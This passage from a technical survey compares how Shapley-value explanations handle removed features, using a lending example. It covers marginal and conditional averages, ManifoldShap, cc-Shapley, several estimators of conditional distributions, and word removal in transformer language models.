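Chen and colleagues reply that both averages make sense if we use each for the right purpose. They call the marginal average "true to the model" and the conditional average "true to the data". The two are equal when the features are independent. In their example, the model is $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, all features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the input is $(1, 1, 1)$. With independent features, both averages give Shapley values of 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$,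 their conditional values become $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$, which move closer together as the correlation grows, while their marginal values stay at 2 and 3.

As an example for the marginal average, they trained a logistic regression, which is linear in the log-odds, on records from the peer-to-peer lending site LendingClub to predict who would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their means, highest-ranked first. The predicted risk fell much faster when the Shapley values came from the marginal average.

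This result was certain in advance, because a feature's marginal Shapley value in a linear model equals the drop in output when that feature is set to its mean. The marginal ranking therefore always picks the change with the largest effect. Chen and colleagues give much the same explanation. The experiment illustrates what the marginal average measures, but it can't show that refused applicants are better off with it, since few people can change one line of their application to the national average without changing the others.

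Their example for the conditional average comes from cancer research, where researchers use the model only to find out which genes matter. They took measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, picked 40 of the genes at random, and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 measurements plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once using the conditional average and once using the marginal one. Both rankings found more of the 40 genes than a random order would, and the conditional ranking found more than the marginal one.

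A Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and it may keep the wrong one. The conditional average gives the dropped genes some of the credit, while the marginal average gives them none, so the conditional average is more helpful for shortlisting genes for further tests.

Chen and colleagues also found a way to spread the credit among correlated genes with less computation. They fitted an Elastic Net, which adds a second penalty that makes correlated genes share the weight, and explained it with the marginal average. This worked about as well as explaining the Lasso with the conditional average. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. A researcher who can choose the model may therefore not need the conditional average, but an auditor has to explain whatever model the lender uses.

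Chen and colleagues think truth to the model is the better aim for most explanations, because most people who ask for one want to understand the model itself. Covert and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Chen's paper, acknowledge that the conditional average can make features the model doesn't use look important, and that other removal rules may suit users who care about how the model calculates its predictions.

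### Cutting the input, but only where there are data

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, look for a middle way. Two of them had argued for the marginal average with Janzing, and they still hold that keeping a feature means setting an input. But they also want to avoid off-distribution inputs, partly because a dishonest developer can exploit them. Their method, ManifoldShap, requires a region $Z$ that contains the realistic inputs. If the features have no causal effects on each other as inputs, the rule is

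$$F_Z(x_S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_R)\,\mathbf{1}\{(x_S, X_R) \in Z\}\bigr]}{P\bigl((x_S, X_R) \in Z\bigr)},$$

where $X_R$ follows its marginal distribution and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for inputs inside $Z$ and 0 for the rest. In other words, we draw replacements as we would for the marginal average, throw away the combinations outside $Z$ and average the model's outputs for the others. Nothing that the model does outside $Z$ can affect the result. If someone changes the model by at most $\delta$ inside $Z$, then $F_Z$ changes by at most $\delta$ as well.

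The results depend heavily on the size of $Z$. If the lender includes all four kinds of applicant, $F_Z$ is the marginal average. Suppose instead that it includes only kinds that make up more than 15 per cent of applicants, which leaves those with both features and those with neither. The program $g$ reads only the job field. Keeping savings now gives an output of 1, because all applicants in $Z$ with savings also have a job. The mean output over $Z$ is $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. The unused savings feature therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.125, more than the 0.079 it got under the conditional average.

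Excluding a fifth of all applicants is extreme, but milder exclusions have the same problem. Taufiq and colleagues describe it as a trade-off in which a larger $Z$ brings the values closer to those of the marginal average, while a smaller one gives more protection against strange behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

They measured both sides of this trade-off with two features that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.85, and a model that outputs the first and ignores the second. They chose $Z$ to contain about 99.9 per cent of the data. The ignored feature got the larger Shapley value in over 30 per cent of 500 cases under the conditional average, 4 per cent under ManifoldShap and none under the marginal average. The result for the conditional average is close to the theoretical value of about 32 per cent. The conditional Shapley values are $x_1 - \rho x_2/2$ and $\rho x_2/2$,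 and the second is larger in absolute value with probability $\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$.

They then changed the model outside $Z$ so that it also used the second feature there. The new model made the same predictions as the original for nearly all real cases, but the marginal average now ranked the second feature first in more than half of them, compared with about 10 per cent under ManifoldShap.

In another experiment, Taufiq and colleagues used court records of 6,172 defendants in Florida and followed a method by Slack and colleagues for building a discriminatory model that passes an audit. The classifier used only race on realistic inputs and only two made-up columns on unrealistic ones. In this version, the made-up columns were correlated with race. Both the marginal and the conditional average ranked a made-up column first more often than race. The marginal average failed because it ran the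 classifier on unrealistic inputs, and the conditional average failed because the columns were correlated with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked a made-up column first.

The last result is encouraging, but the test favoured ManifoldShap because the classifier changed its behaviour at the edge of the same region that ManifoldShap used. A real auditor would have to guess where that edge was. The judgement of the conditional average also assumes that cutting inputs gives the right answer. Someone who wants to know what can be learned about the prediction from the made-up columns would expect those columns to get some credit.

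### Information about the outcome can still mislead

Being true to the data may sound like enough for scientific work, but Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how it can suggest the wrong conclusion with only two features. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose $G$ to find out whether he has diabetes. He was supposed to skip breakfast but didn't, and his carbohydrate intake was $C$. Glucose follows

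$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $Y$ is 1 if he has diabetes and 0 if not, and $U$ is random noise. In this example, 15 per cent of patients have diabetes, and what a patient eats for breakfast has no connection with whether he has it.

So $C$ alone gives us no information about diabetes. But suppose we already know that his glucose is 135. The chance that he has diabetes is then about two in three if his intake was 60, but below 1 per cent if it was 100, because a breakfast that large is enough to explain the reading. So $C$ gets negative Shapley values when it is high, and a careless reader might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

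Statisticians call this collider bias. Glucose is a collider because breakfast and diabetes both affect it. These two causes are unrelated until we learn the glucose level, and then evidence for one counts against the other. Martin and Haufe found the same problem in a simulation where a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes but got negative Shapley values, because glucose and average blood sugar were colliders.

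Switching to the marginal average wouldn't help. A good diagnostic program should lower its estimate when a high reading follows a large breakfast, so cutting the $C$ input would also show a negative effect. Both explanations correctly describe how the program or the doctor should use the number, but it is a mistake to read them as describing what breakfast does to people.

The alternative that Martin and Haufe propose, cc-Shapley, treats the feature under study differently from the others. It observes that feature but sets the others by intervention:

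$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)].$$

These differences replace the brackets in the Shapley formula. If we set a patient's glucose ourselves, we can't infer anything about its causes from it, so his breakfast can't be evidence for or against diabetes, and $C$ gets zero. Glucose keeps its positive value, and we can still use breakfast to interpret it. Also intervening on the feature under study would go too far. Changing someone's glucose doesn't give him diabetes, so glucose would get zero as well.

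A drawback of this definition is that the shares need not add up to the prediction minus the mean. A feature is observed when we measure its own importance but set when it forms the background for another, so the differences don't all come from a single $v$. In the breakfast example, the shares add up to 0.15 less than the average of two predictions, one from glucose alone and one from both features.

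The method also requires a causal graph with no hidden common causes, and Martin and Haufe say that it doesn't currently scale to many features. They were able to test it on real measurements of eight proteins because biologists already had a causal graph for those proteins. Most importantly for the lender, cc-Shapley explains the outcome $Y$, not the output of a given program $f$. It could help a researcher who wants to know how savings relate to repayment, but not an applicant who wants to know why this particular model gave her 0.9.

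## Ways to approximate the conditional average

Averaging over everyone who matches the applicant on the kept features is simple with the lender's two features, but it gets much harder as the number of features grows. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ sets of kept features. Keeping everything gives $f(x)$ and keeping nothing gives the overall mean, but each of the other sets has its own conditional distribution, so 12 features require 4,094 distributions. The matching groups also shrink as we keep more features. If a lender has 10,000 applicants and each yes/no feature splits them evenly and independently, only about 10 people will match the applicant on ten features.

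*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) divides the methods into two broad groups. Sampling methods draw replacement values that fit the kept features, run $f$ on each, and average the outputs. Regression methods train another model to predict that average from the kept features. With 100 draws for each set of kept features, a sampling method needs 409,400 runs of $f$ to explain the output for one applicant with 12 features. A regression method needs 4,094 runs of the second model, which must first be trained.

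### Matching rows

The simplest sampling method takes replacements only from rows that agree with the applicant on the kept features. To see how this can fail, suppose every feature is recorded so precisely that no two applicants share a value. The only row that matches the applicant's income is then her own, so keeping her income gives $f(x)$, and so does keeping any other feature. In each ordering of the features, the first one added accounts for the whole change in output. Each feature comes first in $1/d$ of the orderings, so

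$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]}{d} \quad \text{for every } i.$$

For an applicant whose score is 0.26 above the average, 12 features would get about 0.022 each, including any that the model ignores.

We can avoid this by accepting similar rows instead of identical ones. Covert and colleagues mention a version that uses cohorts of similar rows, and Olsen and Christensen describe one that samples from training cases resembling the applicant on the kept features. We then have to decide how similar the rows must be. A very broad cohort gives a result close to the marginal average. If each kept feature must fall within a band that holds 10 per cent of applicants, and the features are unrelated, only one applicant in 100,000 will match on five features. Real features are usually related, which leaves more matches, but the number still falls quickly as we keep more features.

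### Gaussian and copula models

Instead of looking for matching rows, we can describe how all the features vary together and derive every conditional distribution from that description. Aas, Jullum and Løland proposed doing this with a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which extends the bell curve to several features. If the features have means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the removed features given the kept ones also follow a Gaussian distribution, with

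$$\text{mean } \mu_R + \Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \text{covariance } \Sigma_{RR} - \Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{SR}.$$

The subscripts mark the rows and columns for the removed and kept features. For 12 features we need to estimate only 12 means and 78 variances and covariances, and these 90 numbers determine all 4,094 distributions. Suppose income and savings each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. If an applicant's income is 1, we draw her savings from a bell curve with a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.36.

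Savings rarely follow a bell curve, though. Most people have a little and a few have a lot, so samples from a fitted Gaussian will sometimes be negative. A copula avoids this by modeling the distribution of each feature separately from the way the features depend on each other. In the Gaussian version, we convert each value to its percentile, then to the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian. We draw the removed features with the formula above and convert the results back, so every draw lies in the range of savings that real applicants have.

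The Gaussian copula still describes the dependence between two features with a single correlation. If low incomes and low savings go together much more closely than high incomes and high savings do, the copula will get the dependence wrong at one end or both. A vine copula is more flexible because it builds the joint distribution from many two-feature copulas, one for each pair of features. That means 66 copulas for 12 features and 4,950 for 100. Gnasso considers this practical for dozens of features but computationally demanding beyond about 100, unless we treat weakly linked pairs as independent. For more than a few hundred features, he recommends grouping correlated features and explaining each group as a whole.

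These models are also designed for continuous features. Olsen and Christensen's comparison gives no results for the Gaussian and copula methods on its two datasets with categorical features.

### Generative models

A generative model learns to produce realistic data from examples. FIDO-CA, a method for images, uses one to fill in a removed region based on the rest of the picture. Covert and colleagues point out that if the generator is perfect, its samples come from the true conditional distribution, so the original model's average output over many fills is the conditional average.

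FIDO-CA's output for a single fill estimates the conditional average from one draw. If the lender keeps the steady job and draws savings once, the output is 0.9 six times in seven and 0.5 otherwise. The standard deviation is 0.14, so one draw gives only a rough estimate of the true average, 0.843. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard error to 0.014.

Frye and colleagues did something similar with a variant of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each case into a few random variables and reconstructs the case from them. In both approaches, one network learns the conditional distributions for every set of kept features. Covert and colleagues say that this scales better than training a separate model for each set and works well for images.

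The generator is hard to train, however, because it has to produce every removed pixel, including details that don't affect $f$. It can also produce realistic fills in the wrong proportions. For example, most people with steady jobs have savings, so a generator might always fill in savings for the lender's applicant. Every applicant it produced would be plausible, but the average would be 0.9 instead of 0.843.

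### TreeSHAP's path weights

Without a background dataset, TreeSHAP draws no replacement values for the removed features. Instead, at each split on a removed feature, it weights the branches by their training counts. This is fast, but the result depends on the order of the splits.

Suppose the lender's model is a single tree that splits on the job first and then on savings. If we keep the steady job, we follow the job branch, where six in seven cases have savings, and get the conditional average of 0.843. If we keep savings and remove the job, we reach the job split first. There, 70 per cent of all cases go one way and 30 per cent the other, so the output is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.72$, the marginal average. A tree that splits on savings first makes the same predictions but leads to a different explanation:

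| Method | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | Job's Shapley value | Savings' Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path weights, job first | 0.843 | 0.72 | 0.191 | 0.069 |
| Path weights, savings first | 0.78 | 0.814 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| Exact conditional average | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.144 | 0.116 |

The job gets almost three times as much credit as savings in one tree and less than savings in the other. The trees in a large collection usually split on the features in many different orders, so some of these differences average out.

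Covert and colleagues classify TreeSHAP's rule as consistent with no distribution over the features. For the tree that splits on the job first, the rule gives 0.72 for applicants with savings and 0.38 for those without. These can both be conditional averages only if jobs are equally common in the two groups. But the rule also gives 0.843 for applicants with a job and 0.167 for those without, which requires savings to be more common among people with jobs. No population of applicants could meet both requirements.

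### Training a surrogate model

A surrogate model predicts the average output directly. To train one, we take a row from the data, hide a random set of its features, and ask a second model $F$ to predict what $f$ outputs for the complete row. Covert and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_F\ \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[\ell\bigl(F(X_S),\, f(X)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for the difference between the two outputs. Hidden features need a code that can't be mistaken for a real value. The lender can't use zero, which means no savings, but it could use $-1$, or add a column for each feature that records whether it is hidden. The lender doesn't need to know who repaid, because the target is the output of its own model.

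At first it may seem odd that this leads to an average, since the surrogate's target is always the output for one particular person. But many people share the same kept values, and the surrogate has to give them all the same answer. Call that answer $c$, and let $m = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ be the conditional average. If the penalty is the squared error, we can write $f(X) - c$ as $(f(X) - m) + (m - c)$ and expand the square:

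$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - c)^2 \mid x_S\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - m)^2 \mid x_S\bigr] + 2(m - c)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) - m \mid x_S\bigr] + (m - c)^2.$$

The middle term is zero because $m$ is the mean of $f(X)$ in this group. The first term doesn't depend on $c$, so the error is smallest when $c = m$.

For applicants with a steady job, answering 0.9 gives an average squared error of 0.0229, while answering 0.843 gives 0.0196. No single answer can do better, because the remaining error is the variance of the scores among these applicants. With the absolute error, the best answer would be the median, which is 0.9 because most of these applicants have savings. Covert and colleagues prove that minimizing cross-entropy also leads to the conditional average when $f$ outputs class probabilities.

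How often we train the surrogate on each set of features matters in practice, although in theory it's enough that every set has some chance of coming up. If we keep each of 100 features with probability one half, almost every training example will have between 35 and 65 features, and the surrogate will have to extrapolate when given only three. The Shapley formula gives every set size the same total weight, so it makes more sense to choose the size first, with equal probability, and then choose which features to keep.

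The surrogate may also differ slightly from $f$ when nothing is hidden. We can restore the extension condition by using $f$ itself for complete inputs.

### Drawing subsets independently of the input

The proof assumes that people who appear in training with the same kept features are a fair sample of everyone with those values. This fails if the choice of which features to hide depends on the input. The surrogate then learns

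$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S,\ S \text{ was chosen}\bigr],$$

and the choice can reveal information about the hidden values.

L2X, short for "learning to explain", has this problem. It trains two networks together. A selector chooses a few features for each input, and a surrogate predicts the output of $f$ from the chosen features. Training rewards the pair for accurate predictions, whether the information comes from the feature values or from the selector's choice. If the lender allows only one feature per applicant, the two networks can reach zero error like this:

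| Applicant | Score | Feature chosen | Surrogate's output | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, savings | 0.9 | has a job | 0.9 | 0.843 |
| Job, no savings | 0.5 | has no savings | 0.5 | 0.233 |
| No job, savings | 0.3 | has savings | 0.3 | 0.814 |
| No job, no savings | 0.1 | has no job | 0.1 | 0.167 |

The surrogate can recover every score exactly from a single yes/no feature only because the selector's choice of feature gives it extra information. Two possible answers can't distinguish four kinds of applicant. The third row is especially misleading because it suggests that the model gives a score of 0.3 when the only known feature is that an applicant has savings. The average score for applicants with savings is 0.814. The score in the third row is lower because the selector chose savings only for applicants without jobs.

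INVASE also uses a selector, but it trains on actual outcomes instead of the outputs of $f$. Covert and colleagues say that dependence on the selector may prevent both methods from accurately approximating the conditional average.

REAL-X fixes the problem by training its surrogate on random subsets of features, drawn independently of the input. The selector still chooses features for each applicant, but its choices no longer affect what the surrogate learns. In the lender's case, the surrogate would output 0.814 for anyone with savings when given only that feature. For an applicant with savings but no job, the selector would now do better to choose the job feature, because the surrogate would then output 0.167, which is closer to the true score of 0.3.

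### Learning from outcomes instead of the model's outputs

We can also train the original model to handle hidden features from the start. The objective is almost the same as for a surrogate, with the actual outcome $Y$ in place of $f(X)$:

$$\min_F\ \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\,\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[\ell\bigl(F(X_S),\, Y\bigr)\bigr].$$

If training succeeds perfectly, $F(x_S)$ is the true average outcome for people with those kept values. Averaging $F$'s predictions from complete inputs over the same people also gives $F(x_S)$. As with a surrogate, we have to choose $S$ independently of the data, which here includes the outcome as well as the features.

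A lender that builds a new model this way gets predictions and explanations from the same model. But if it already uses $f$, training a new model on outcomes can explain the wrong thing. Suppose that applicants with both a job and savings actually repay 80 per cent of the time, not the 90 per cent that $f$ predicts, and that those with a job but no savings repay 50 per cent of the time. With the job kept and savings hidden, the new model outputs

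$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.5}{0.7} \approx 0.757,$$

whereas the conditional average of $f$ is 0.843. Both numbers are correct. The first is the repayment rate among people with steady jobs, and the second is the average score that the lender's model gives them.

Mixing the two would misstate the effect of hiding a feature. If we subtract 0.757 from our applicant's score of 0.9, hiding her savings seems to lower the score by 0.143. Only 0.057 of that comes from hiding her savings, and the other 0.086 is the model's overestimate of repayment among people with steady jobs. A surrogate trained on $f$ copies the overestimate, which is correct because the applicant wants to know about the score she received.

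The original IME, which trains a separate model for each set of features, also learns from outcomes. So do SPVIM and Shapley Net Effects, which uses linear models. Covert and colleagues expect separate models to give the best approximation because each one has a relatively simple task, but the number of models doubles with every added feature. For 12 features, there are 4,095 non-empty sets. Methods that remove only one feature at a time need far fewer models. Feature ablation, also called LOCO, needs 13 models for 12 features, one trained on all 12 and 12 that each leave out one feature.

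When a separate model is trained for each set of features, the estimated effect of adding a feature is the difference between two models' outputs, which may also differ for reasons unrelated to the feature. If each output has an independent training error with a standard deviation of 0.02, a useless feature will appear to change the prediction by an amount with a standard deviation of about 0.028. Averaging over many sets reduces this error, but only if the errors aren't mostly in the same direction.

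### A foundation model for tables

A separate model can learn the outputs of $f$ instead of the outcomes, which avoids the mismatch with the model in use. Until recently, this was impractical with large neural networks because each set of features needed its own training run. Olsen and Christensen test whether TabPFN, a network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, can avoid these runs. Given a table with known answers and some new rows, TabPFN predicts the missing answers without further training. For each set of kept features, Olsen and Christensen give it only those columns, with the outputs of $f$ as the answers.

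Olsen and Christensen first tried this on simulated data with eight features that followed a joint Gaussian distribution, so that they could calculate the true Shapley values. The correlation between neighbouring features ranged from 0 to 0.9. They used 1,000 cases for training and 250 for testing, and the model they explained was smooth and had interactions between features. TabPFN did better than the other regression methods. The Gaussian and copula methods did better still, but the data matched their assumptions exactly. When Olsen and Christensen replaced the Gaussian with another distribution, these two methods did notably worse.

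For real data, nobody knows the true conditional averages, but we can still compare estimates using a score based on the derivation for the surrogate. This score is the average squared difference between $f(x)$ and the estimate, over all sets of features and all test cases. It consists of the estimation error plus variation that no method can remove, so lower is better, but even a perfect method wouldn't reach zero.

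Olsen and Christensen used five public datasets with 7 to 14 features. TabPFN had the best score on three of them. In one, the task was to predict the age of abalone, a type of sea snail, from physical measurements. TabPFN's score there was 3.3 per cent better than the previous best method's, and it took about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours. The times aren't directly comparable, because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the older method ran on an ordinary processor. The conditional averages may have improved by more than 3.3 per cent, since the score includes variation that neither method could remove.

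On the other two datasets, the models to explain were built from decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as slightly worse than tree-based regression in these cases. That is fair for Adult, a census dataset, where TabPFN scored 0.029 and the best tree-based methods about 0.027. It seems generous for the wine dataset, where separate random forests scored 0.071, the best version of TabPFN 0.129, and a method that ignored all dependence between features 0.145. The forests took more than nine hours and TabPFN less than half an hour, so the choice depends partly on how long the user can wait. It also helps to choose an estimator that resembles the model to explain, as Olsen and Christensen recommend.

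They also tried TabPFN as a single surrogate for all sets of features, in two ways:

1. They gave it complete rows as examples and marked the removed features as missing only when asking for predictions.
2. They hid features in the examples as well, so that it could learn from rows with the same gaps.

TabPFN accepts missing values, but that wasn't enough to produce good conditional averages. On the abalone data with only continuous features, one version scored 5.07 with complete examples, 1.19 when the examples had missing values, and 1.14 when each feature set had its own columns. Olsen and Christensen suspect that TabPFN's synthetic training data contained few tables with whole columns missing.

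The surrogate can also have too few examples to learn from. With the table limited to 50,000 rows, there are almost 400 examples for each subset of the features when there are 7 features, but only 3 when there are 14.

### Confidence intervals

All of these methods produce a number, but most don't say how far it might be from the true value. Gnasso derives confidence intervals for a global version of conditional importance, which measures how much each feature helps to predict the output of $f$ over a whole population. The value of a set of features is

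$$V(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(f(X) - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

which is minus the variation in the output that remains when we know only those features. The Shapley formula then divides the total variation among the features.

Gnasso estimates the inner average from 20 draws of a Gaussian copula. Squaring a noisy estimate makes the result too large on average, even if the estimate itself is unbiased. For our applicant with only her job kept, the true squared difference is about 0.0033, and the noise from 20 draws adds another 0.0010. Gnasso removes this bias by splitting the draws into two groups of 10, with averages $\hat v_a$ and $\hat v_b$, and replacing the square with a product:

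$$(f(x) - \hat v_a)(f(x) - \hat v_b).$$

The errors in the two averages are independent, so they don't inflate the product on average. Gnasso also fits the copula on one part of the data and calculates the importance on another.

A 95 per cent interval should contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions. With 500 simulated cases and five unrelated features, the intervals did so between 91 and 96 per cent of the time. They became much less reliable when the first two features were correlated:

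| Relationship between the first two features | Coverage, first feature | Coverage, second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Correlation 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Correlation 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Correlation 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Closer at low values than at high ones | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The Gaussian copula was the wrong model for the data in the last row. At a correlation of 0.9 it was the right model, but the calculated standard errors were too small, even with more data. Gnasso suggests that when correlations reach about 0.9, users should either report one importance for the correlated group or estimate the uncertainty by resampling. In his results, coverage for the second feature had already fallen to 0.78 at a correlation of 0.6, so it seems better to start doing this at lower correlations. This is a problem for the conditional average because its main attraction is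 that it takes correlations into account.

He also applied the method to data on concrete strength and Californian house prices. All eight features in each dataset had an importance significantly above zero, but the models may not have used all eight. In one of his simulations, the model ignored a feature, but the method still found it significant in all 60 repetitions because it had a correlation of 0.8 with a feature the model used.

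### Rules from the database

Sometimes part of the dependence between features is known exactly and doesn't need to be estimated. In *RelShap*, Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) consider tables made by combining several database tables. Such a table might include both an applicant's age and her life stage, where age completely determines life stage. The marginal average ignores this rule and may produce an applicant who is 35 and "older". RelShap finds such rules in the database or the data, lets users review them, and allows only replacements that obey them.

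By default, RelShap starts from the marginal average and removes the combinations that break a rule. It therefore accounts for strict rules but not ordinary correlations. In the lender's data, savings are more common among people with jobs, but all four combinations occur, so no rule excludes any of them. RelShap would give 0.78 for a steady job with savings removed, the same as the marginal average.

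Lee and colleagues compared RelShap with three other methods on a model that depends only on whether someone is over 50, unless the input breaks the age rule, in which case it also depends on life stage. KernelSHAP, an ordinary marginal method, broke the rule in 31.8 per cent of the feature sets it evaluated. An estimate of the conditional average broke it in 4.8 per cent, and ManifoldShap in 5.1 per cent. RelShap never broke it and always ranked age above life stage, while the other methods sometimes ranked life stage first.

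The violation counts show that estimates of the conditional distribution can still produce people who could not exist. The rankings are weaker evidence against the conditional average. In the example, everyone in the "older" group is over 50 and everyone in the "young" group is under 50, so for these people life stage predicts the output as well as age does. The exact conditional average gives the two features equal credit, so a tiny estimation error is enough to rank life stage first. The model was also built to respond to the same rule that RelShap enforces.

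Impossible combinations are common outside this test too. On the real and synthetic datasets that Lee and colleagues studied, standard methods broke at least one basic rule in roughly 64 to 74 per cent of the feature sets. Enforcing the rules can also save time. If age determines life stage, keeping age gives the same result as keeping both, so RelShap calculates that result only once. With three features and one such rule, this reduces the number of distinct sets from eight to six.

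An optional mode fills in more values from the original database records. In the paper's example, only one applicant is 35, so keeping age is enough to identify that applicant and copy the rest of the record. This brings back the problem with exact matching, where the first feature added gets all the credit because nobody else in the data shares its value. The search for rules has a similar weakness, because in a small table where every income is different, income appears to determine everything else. Someone has to notice that this is a coincidence, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that false rules would carry over into the explanations.

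### Costs and common failures

Most of these methods also assume that the reference data are complete. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where they are not, such as when hospitals record different tests. The usual remedy is to fill the gaps with estimated values first, but this changes how the features relate to each other. In the paper's experiments with the marginal average, filling the gaps led to mean squared errors up to 3.1 times as large as those of methods that left them alone. The conditional average depends even more on these relationships, so filling gaps beforehand is at least as risky there.

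| Method | Cost | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching rows | no training, but a run of $f$ for each match | many rows for each combination of kept values | too few matches, or cohorts that are too broad |
| Gaussian or copula model | quick to fit for a few features, then many runs of $f$ | mainly continuous features | the wrong form of dependence |
| Generative model | one large network, then many runs of $f$ | a large set of examples | realistic replacements in the wrong proportions |
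| TreeSHAP's path weights | very low | the trees and their training counts | results that depend on the order of splits |
| Surrogate | one extra model, then one run per set | inputs and the outputs of $f$, without outcomes | poor estimates for sets that are rare in training |
| Training with hidden features | one model, trained from the start | inputs and outcomes | explains a different model if $f$ stays in use |
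| Separate models trained on outcomes | up to $2^d - 1$ models | inputs and outcomes | training errors that look like effects of features |
| TabPFN for each set | no new training, but one prediction step per set | a small or medium-sized table with the outputs of $f$ | models with sudden jumps in output |
| RelShap | a search for rules, then fewer distinct sets | database rules, or enough data to find them | misses ordinary correlations and may accept false rules |

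## Removing words and tokens from text

A language model accepts text of almost any length, so we can remove a word by deleting it. For example, deleting "not" from "The film was not only funny but moving" gives "The film was only funny but moving".

But deleting "not" changes more than that one word. Every later word moves up one place, so "only" becomes the fourth word instead of the fifth. The grammar breaks, because "but moving" was the second half of "not only ... but". The meaning also changes, since "only funny" is faint praise. If a program that rates film reviews gives the shorter sentence a lower score, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from losing "not" and how much from these side effects.

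Deletion meets both conditions for a subset extension, because the output depends only on the kept words. But the model gets the same input as if a reviewer had written the shorter sentence, so the input doesn't distinguish an unknown word from one that was never there. This ambiguity arises because a writer can leave a word out, whereas the lender's applicants all had a savings value, whether or not the lender knew it.

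Sometimes we want to know what happens when text is left out. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) scored the passages that a language model had used to answer questions. Each question required two passages, and the others were distractors. The answers improved when the model was asked again with only the highest-scoring passages. Someone deciding what to cut from a prompt should therefore test deletion. Cutting whole passages also damages grammar less than cutting single words.

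We also have to decide what counts as one feature. Language models process text as tokens, which can be words or parts of words. Qin and colleagues remove whole words because different models can split the same word differently. For example, Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B treats it as one token.

### What each method does inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and updates these lists layer by layer. The main step in each layer is attention, which gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. In these models, each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so removing a word such as "not" affects only the model's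 processing of later tokens.

| Method | Later words keep their positions | What fills the gap | Runs per removed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | no | nothing | 1 |
| Mask token | yes | a special token that stands for a hidden word | 1 |
| Padding token | yes | a special token for making texts equally long | 1 |
| Blocked attention | yes | nothing that other tokens can use | 1 |
| Averaging over plausible words | yes | ordinary words that fit the context | 1 for each candidate |

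A mask token has its own embedding, and its effect on the other tokens depends on training. Google trained BERT to predict words that had been replaced with a mask token, so mask tokens were common in its training. Autoregressive models usually have no such token, so the user has to choose a substitute.

Developers add padding tokens to short texts so that a model can process several texts at once. They normally block attention to the padding, so the model never learns to use its embedding. If we replace "not" with a padding token and don't block attention to it, the later words take in information from an embedding that the model never learned to use.

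Blocking attention means that other tokens can't use the removed one. If $s_{ij}$ is the raw score that token $i$ gives to token $j$, the attention weight is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}}},$$

where the sum covers the tokens that $i$ may use. Blocking "not" takes it out of the sum, and the other weights grow so that they still add up to 1. If "only" gave 40 per cent of its attention to "not", each of its other weights grows by a factor of about 1.67.

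We have to block the token in every layer. If we wait until the model writes its answer to block "not", the token "only" has already picked up information about "not" and passes it on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues block removed tokens in all layers and all heads, the separate attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer.

Blocking a token everywhere has the same effect as deleting it, except that later words keep their positions. Two of the three side effects remain. The model still processes "was" followed by "only funny", and a gap in the position numbers is the only sign that a word is missing. Vision transformers that drop tokens have the same gap, but removing a patch of sky rarely changes the meaning of the patch next to it.

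### Averaging over plausible words

*Interpretation of NLP Models through Input Marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) avoids placeholders by averaging the model's output over words that could fill the gap. This is the conditional average, weighted by probabilities from a masked language model such as BERT. If those probabilities are good, nearly all the weight goes to ordinary sentences.

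In our example, almost the only word that fits between "was" and "only funny but moving" is "not", so the average barely differs from the original output and "not" gets almost no credit. In "The film was not good", "very" and "really" would also fit, so "not" gets a lot of credit. As with the lender, the program can use an input that gets a low score. The marginal average helps little with text because it draws words by their overall frequency, which mostly produces ungrammatical sentences like "The film was of only funny but moving".

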